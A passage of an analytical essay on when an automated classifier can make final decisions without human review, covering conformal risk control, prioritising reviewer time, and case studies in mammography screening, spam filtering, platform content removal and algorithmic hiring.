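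Getting suitable training data is a bigger practical problem. Learning to defer needs cases that have both a reviewer's decision and a reliable correct answer. Reviewers in a working system mostly judge what the filter flags, so their records provide little evidence of how well they would judge the cases it clears. Madras and colleagues suggest that decisions from many people can stand in for those of a particular reviewer. That may work for mistakes most people share, but it would miss a reviewer's own weaknesses. A rule trained on rested reviewers' decisions will also hand on too many cases to tired reviewers.

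### Conformal risk control

None of these methods guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal risk control, however, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, does guarantee one, even if the classifier's confidence isn't calibrated. It uses a fresh set of labelled cases to choose the threshold.

Suppose an operator wants the filter to decide a case alone and get it wrong no more than a share $\alpha$ of the time. They take $n$ labelled cases and count how many errors, $k$, the filter would make at each threshold. They then choose the lowest confidence threshold such that, there and at every higher threshold,

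$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 1,999 labelled cases and a target of 1%, the filter may make up to 19 errors. The method guarantees that the chance of an unreviewed error on the next case is at most 1%. A filter with poor confidence scores has the same guarantee but must hand on more cases to meet it.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of labelled cases the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a higher error rate. The 1% is a share of all cases, including those handed on. If the filter decides only a tenth of the cases, up to 10% of its decisions could be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover each language or type of content separately.

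If only one item in 1,000 is harmful, even a filter that clears everything meets a 1% target. The operator can instead limit the miss rate, the share of harmful cases the filter clears, by using only harmful cases as the labelled set. To keep the expected miss rate at or below 5%, the filter may miss at most nine cases in a set of 199. But those 199 have to represent the harmful cases the filter will receive, including the kinds it clears, and finding them takes the large random samples described earlier.

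The method assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and that the order of cases doesn't matter. This assumption fails when the traffic changes or people learn how to get past the filter. The method also assumes that handing on more cases can only reduce the loss. This is true if the operator counts only the filter's errors, but may be false if they also count the reviewer's, because a reviewer can change right answers to wrong ones. A guarantee about unreviewed errors therefore doesn't limit the total number of errors that remain after review.

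### When there are too few reviewers

An operator may have more cases above the break-even limit than reviewers can handle. The best use of their time is to rank cases by the loss a review would be expected to prevent:

$$v = pqL - (1-p)fH$$

Suppose reviewers never spoil a right answer and three kinds of post are waiting:

| Posts waiting | Chance the filter is wrong | Loss if the error stands | Share of errors corrected | Loss prevented per review |
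|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous insults | 45% | 20 | 70% | 6.3 |
| Possible threats in a language the reviewers barely know | 30% | 1,000 | 5% | 15 |
| Possible threats in the reviewers' own language | 3% | 1,000 | 80% | 24 |

Ranking by uncertainty would put these in exactly the wrong order. If reviewers have time for 240 posts, reviewing insults prevents a loss of about 1,500, while reviewing threats in their own language prevents about 5,800. A better reviewer would help most with the posts in the middle row, where a moderator who knows the language and corrects 80% of errors would prevent a loss of 240 per post, ten times as much as any other review in the table.

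If some reviews take longer than others, the operator should rank cases by the loss prevented per minute of review. If a threat took ten minutes to review and an insult two, the insults would come ahead of the threats in the reviewers' own language, because the loss prevented per minute would be 3.2 for the insults and 2.4 for the threats.

A limit on reviewers' time works like a higher price for each review. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of cases handed on is equivalent to charging a fixed cost per case. Suppose a review costs 2 in reviewer time, but the least valuable review that fits into the day prevents a loss of 9. An extra case then has to prevent a loss of more than 9 to take that review's place. If the reviewer corrects 80% of errors and each error costs 1,000, the break-even error rate rises from 0.25% to about 1.1%.

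Longer queues can also make reviewers less accurate, as the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers suggests. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the errors on a day's 240 threats, but only 70% when 50 insults are added to the queue. Reviewing the insults would prevent a loss of 315, but the additional errors missed on the threats would increase losses by 720.

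## Conditions for giving a filter the last word, tested on four uses

However an operator ranks cases for review, some end up too low on the list for anyone to reach, and the filter decides those alone. The break-even formula can show whether that is acceptable, but only if the operator knows what an error costs, how often the filter is wrong and how good the reviewer is. Few operators know all of this. Five conditions are easier to check:

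1. An error costs little, or somebody can undo it.
2. The operator measures the errors on the side that nobody reviews, and keeps measuring them.
3. The available review would not correct enough errors to pay for itself.
4. The person affected can contest the result, or has another route to what they wanted.
5. Few people are trying to fool the filter, or the operator watches for those who do.

An operator has to check the five conditions separately for the cases the filter flags and the cases it clears, because wrongly deleting a post and wrongly allowing a threat harm different people. Even when all five are met, the law may still require human involvement in the decision.

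### Why no single condition is enough

Reviewing a decision wastes money if the review costs more than a mistake would. But operators tend to count only their own losses. Australian Catholic University could reverse its decision to withhold a student's results, but this took six months, during which the student was applying for jobs. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be reversed.

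An operator who doesn't measure a filter's error rate can only guess at it, and so can only guess whether review would be worthwhile. But a carefully measured filter can still be bad, as tests of Epic's first sepsis model showed. Measurement protects people only if the operator decides beforehand what miss rate is too high, and then sends more cases to review or switches the filter off when the rate passes that limit.

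Poor review is probably the most tempting reason to let a filter decide, but an operator has other options. In Anthropic's study, the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands would have added almost nothing to its classifier. The break-even formula compares only the classifier alone with the classifier plus those testers. An operator could also improve the review, perhaps by sending reviewers fewer cases or giving them evidence the classifier didn't have, or take no action on the filter's answer.

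In the million-item example, 8.7% of flagged items were harmful. Suppose that each flag leads to an accusation, and that the reviewer can't tell true accusations from false ones. Review would then be useless, and 91% of the accusations would be false. Accusing people would do more good than harm only if a true accusation did over ten times as much good as a false one did harm. Otherwise, nobody should use the classifier to accuse people, with or without a reviewer.

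People who contest a decision often have evidence that no classifier saw, and they look hard for mistakes because the mistakes hurt them. But they can contest only a result they have some reason to doubt. A woman whose mammogram an AI system wrongly clears gets good news and has no reason to appeal. A right of appeal also leaves the work of correcting the filter's mistakes to the people harmed by them.

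Attempts to fool a filter matter because last month's catch rate no longer applies once spammers learn which words trigger the filter. Medical error rates are more stable because illnesses don't change to avoid detection by software. But Epic's model missed most cases of sepsis even though nobody was trying to fool it.

### Mammography

Two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening in Sweden and in Córdoba, Spain. Large trials in both places tested how much of that reading an AI system could replace. Both trials used Transpara 1.7, a commercial program that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

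*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A radiologist therefore read every examination, and the AI score determined only whether a second one did too. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

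The main question was whether dropping the second reader would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women screened. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers set a limit in advance on how much worse the new method could be, in this case 20%, and checked whether the results ruled out a larger increase. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is within the limit but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

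Sensitivity, or the catch rate, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the difference in interval cancers was only 11. Since the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the additional cancers were presumably either ones that a later screening would have found, where earlier detection may save lives, or ones that would never have caused trouble, where detection leads to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported mammography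 detected more cancers during screening*, the study's lead, Kristina Lång, calls for research on later screening rounds. The article also notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a single reader with less experience might not do as well.

MASAI supports using a classifier to choose between one reader and two. It didn't test having no reader, which is the question the Spanish trial, AITIC, took up. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the examinations of the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the 19,917 examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no reading, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with the AI's support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based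 Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed counts:

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The trial allowed the AI strategy to be at most 5% worse on detection and on recalls. Detection passed easily, since it rose by 15.2%. Recalls failed, because they rose by 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recalls passed, but the paper's abstract states that they did not.)

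Recalls went up under the AI strategy because radiologists working with the AI's support recalled more women. A woman whose examination the AI cleared could not be recalled, so every recall came from an examination that two radiologists had read. The failed test is therefore not evidence against leaving images unread.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, and the AI strategy missed 24 of them. In 11 of those 24 cases, the AI had given a low score, so no radiologist would have looked at the image. These 11 cancers, about one per 1,800 unread examinations, are the evidence against leaving images unread. Nine of them were in women examined by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, although fewer than half of all the women were examined that way. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might need a lower score threshold for having a radiologist read an image.

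AITIC had a paired design, so every examination also received the standard double reading, which is how the researchers learned about the 11 cancers. But if the AI gave an image a low score and both standard readers missed a cancer in it, that cancer wasn't counted. The trial also can't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because women were diagnosed if either strategy found their cancer.

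Following the 19,917 women until their next screening would reveal many of the uncounted cancers. Norwegian data give a rough idea of how many to expect. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* sorted 1,254 cancers by the AI score of the mammogram, again from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 included only 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 109 of the 305 interval cancers. If the proportions were the same in Córdoba, there would be about 46 interval cancers in addition to the 11 known cancers. However, two radiologists had already failed to find the Norwegian interval cancers, so reading the images again might not have prevented many. Follow-up would give a more accurate catch rate for the AI, but the 11 cancers are a better guide to how many more a human reader would find.

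*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that Norwegian radiologists spent 1,177 working days reading 247,122 screening examinations in 2024. At that pace, double-reading the 19,917 unread examinations in Córdoba to find the 11 cancers would take about 95 days, or nearly nine days per cancer, and probably more because tomosynthesis produces more images. The readings would also lead to some unnecessary recalls, and a few of the 11 women might have done just as well with a later diagnosis. Even so, many health services would consider nine days of reading per cancer worthwhile. The shortage of radiologists weakens this argument less than one might expect, because screen-reading took up only 9% of the Norwegian radiologists' working time, and cutting it by 64% would free about 6% of that time.

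A programme would also have to repeat its measurements whenever the software changed. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version of one commercial model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had already found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%.

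For clearing images, the evidence therefore supports dropping one of the two readers, but not yet both. The additional cancers found in AITIC were all in images that radiologists read, so a programme could keep that benefit and still have one person read each low-score image. This would take 32% fewer readings than reading every image twice. A programme that goes further should have radiologists read a random sample of low-score images, and should track later cancers among the women whose images nobody read.

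ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, is the best reason to think this too cautious. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers there as two radiologists did (confidence interval 93% to 104%). This weakens the case for keeping a human reader to improve detection, but AI and radiologists can miss different cancers even when they find similar numbers. In AITIC, each strategy found cancers that the other missed, and a radiologist who reads the low-score images can catch some that the AI would miss.

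Flagging is much easier to decide. The AI shouldn't recall anyone without a radiologist's agreement. If every score from 8 to 10 had led directly to a recall, the Córdoba programme would have recalled over a third of the women it screened, and only about 2% of those recalled would have had a known cancer.

### Spam filtering

With spam, most errors cost little and the user can correct many of them, but the senders work hard to get past the filter.

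How much the spam folder protects users depends on how often they check it. Suppose someone receives 40 genuine messages and 20 spam messages a day, and the filter wrongly flags one genuine message in 1,000. In a year, the folder collects about 15 genuine messages among roughly 7,300 spam messages. Checking it for one minute a week takes 52 minutes a year, or about three and a half minutes per genuine message if the user spots all 15. They probably won't, because people easily miss rare targets. Checking is still worth the time for someone waiting for a job offer, but not for someone whose misfiled mail is mostly newsletters.

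Those rates are invented, and email providers' advertised figures would not replace them, because they give the catch rate, the share of spam blocked. A user deciding whether to trust the spam folder needs the false-alarm rate, which is harder to establish. The user in this example would learn very little from reading the whole folder for two weeks, because only 560 genuine messages would arrive in that time and the filter would most likely misfile one or none. A provider can combine corrections from millions of users, but those include only the mistakes that users noticed.

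The spam folder also doesn't contain everything the filter stops. Providers refuse some messages on arrival, so the recipient can't find them by searching the folder. Unless the sender receives a delivery failure notice, neither person will know the message was refused. Many providers also delete old spam after a fixed period, often 30 days.

A fast filter can therefore have the last word on moving a message to a folder, as long as the user can open the folder and the provider keeps messages there long enough. Silent deletion is much harder to defend, except for messages that are dangerous in themselves, such as those carrying known malware. Many users hardly ever check the folder, so for them recovery is mostly theoretical, but users expecting something important can look there, and a false alarm would harm them most.

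The filter seldom has the last word on the messages it clears, because the user reviews them too. That review works well for advertising, which most people recognise at a glance, but badly for phishing, in which a message imitates a bank or an employer to steal a password. The sender designs the message to fool the user, who may not get stolen money back. The provider should therefore assume that the user's review is weak and add other protection, such as checking a link when the user clicks it or requiring more than a password to log in.

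### Removal of posts

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems with no human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The number of human moderators covering the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the accuracy of the company's moderation as 99.2% for the first half of 2025 but doesn't explain how the company checked it. For the second half, Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions. The two figures may not measure the same thing. If the 97.6% rate also applied in 2026, TikTok's automated systems would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months.

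Reviewing every automated removal before it took effect would be expensive but possible. At one minute each, 98 million removals would occupy about 1,800 full-time moderators for six months, fewer than the roughly 2,600 that TikTok has shed since October 2024. The stronger objection is that reviewers might introduce more errors than they fix. The reviewer in an earlier example, who corrects half of a filter's errors but reverses 2% of its correct decisions, reduces errors only if the filter is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. At the stated error rate of 2.4%, that reviewer would increase the total number of errors.

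Appeals give the same reviewer a much better chance of helping, because users mostly complain about decisions they think are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally over two years. In *DSA appeals do they work*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports that the largest services at least partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of Tumblr users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. These figures include decisions by both people and classifiers.

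None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them by mistake. One in ten of the users whose posts were mistakenly removed appeals, and so do 4,750 users whose posts did break the rules. The platform reverses 80% of the mistaken removals that are appealed and rejects all the other appeals. It then reports 4,000 reversals, which is 41% of appeals and 0.4% of removals. The true error rate is 5%, which the first figure overstates about eightfold and the second understates by more than 90%.

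In this example, reversals understate the number of errors because most wronged users never appeal and the platform upholds some of its own mistakes. Rulings by outside bodies offer some evidence that platforms uphold mistakes. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* puts the share at over three quarters for one of those bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, but this includes cases the user won because the platform never sent it the content. The figures show that platforms uphold some mistakes, but not how many, because people who pursue a dispute that far are an unusual group.

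Outsiders can't easily check the platforms' reports either. Since July 2025 the EU has required platforms to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first such reports from eight large platforms with the 630 million individual decisions those platforms had entered in the EU's public database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X took a median of 30.9 days to submit a decision to the database. Earlier research the paper cites found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their reports but not in the database. Outsiders can't estimate how often automated removals are wrong without knowing which removals were automated.

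A fast classifier can reasonably make the final decision to remove an ordinary post, provided that users can appeal quickly and the platform also checks a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. Platforms may not offer an effective appeal. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (EU Reporter, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was not letting users challenge decisions effectively on Facebook and Instagram. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police does more damage than removing a post, so a person should review the case first.

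Timing is the main difficulty with this verdict. If a platform restores a post about a demonstration a week after the event, the author has won the appeal too late to reach the intended audience. Leaving every post up until a reviewer has checked it would avoid this, but threats and videos of attacks would spread in the meantime. A platform can reduce the harm, but not eliminate it, by reviewing appeals about current events first.

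The case for letting a classifier clear posts is weaker, even though platforms have little alternative. Users report some of the filter's misses, but not drug sales that suit both buyer and seller, and sellers have an incentive to learn what the filter misses. For harms that nobody involved will report, a platform should treat the filter's decision as final only if it regularly checks a sample of the posts the filter clears.

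### Rejection of job applicants

A hiring classifier flags applicants who seem suitable and sends them to a recruiter. The rest, including any suitable applicants it missed, are usually rejected without anyone reading their applications.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Applications that scored below 0.5, 41.8% of the total, were labeled "not recommended".

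Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally try another. This is a real safeguard only if the second employer makes up its own mind. At the average rejection rate, four independent decisions would all go against the same person about 3% of the time. Among the 35,712 people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, the classifiers rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4%, compared with about 0.02% for independent decisions at the average rate. (Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The result for four applications is much more secure.)

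The employers' decisions were linked partly because their classifiers used the same evidence. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant received the same score from each.

Rejection from every job doesn't prove that the classifiers were wrong, because some applicants may have been unsuitable for all the jobs they applied for, and independent recruiters would have rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compare their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues wrote the applications to be equally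 appealing, so there were few weak candidates for employers to agree on. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing one vendor.

A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants had some chance elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But when the simulated applicants chose among jobs related to the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

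*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether any of this matters. If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people will end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant who narrowly loses one job may get the next, since the winner is no longer competing. This is a good reply to the claim that a shared classifier causes unemployment, but it still matters a great deal to the person rejected whether the next application is a new chance or a repeat of the last decision. The paper also describes an objection about groups, that one shared algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it.

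The pymetrics records contain signs of such a problem that don't appear in the overall figures. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, no racial group's rate fell below that line. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. An employer who checks only the vendor's totals may therefore miss a disparity in its own vacancies, although the test doesn't show that any particular rejection was mistaken.

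Reviewing the rejected applications may well be affordable, too. A typical position received 2,404 applications, of which the classifier would reject about 1,000. At two minutes each, a recruiter could read those in about 33 hours, which is not much if the employer is filling many vacancies. Studies cited by Bommasani and colleagues point both ways, so it is unknown whether the recruiter would choose better than the classifier. An employer could find out by interviewing a random 50 of the rejected applicants for a position without telling the interviewers which ones they were. Unless employers do this, they never learn how the people they turned away would have performed.

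A fast classifier should not make the final decision to reject job applicants. A wrong rejection can seriously harm the applicant, employers rarely measure how often it happens, applicants seldom know enough to contest it, and much the same classifier may screen them when they apply again. Recommending applicants is different, because a wrong recommendation leads to a wasted interview and a recruiter can correct it.

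Somebody has to reject most of 2,404 people, and a tired recruiter who stops reading after the first few hundred isn't obviously fairer than a classifier. But an employer who can't read every application could instead draw lots among the applicants who meet the job's stated requirements and read only the applications drawn. The employer would lose any ability the classifier has to predict who will do the job well, which neither the employer nor Bommasani and colleagues have measured. Each applicant would, however, have a fresh chance at every employer that used a lottery.
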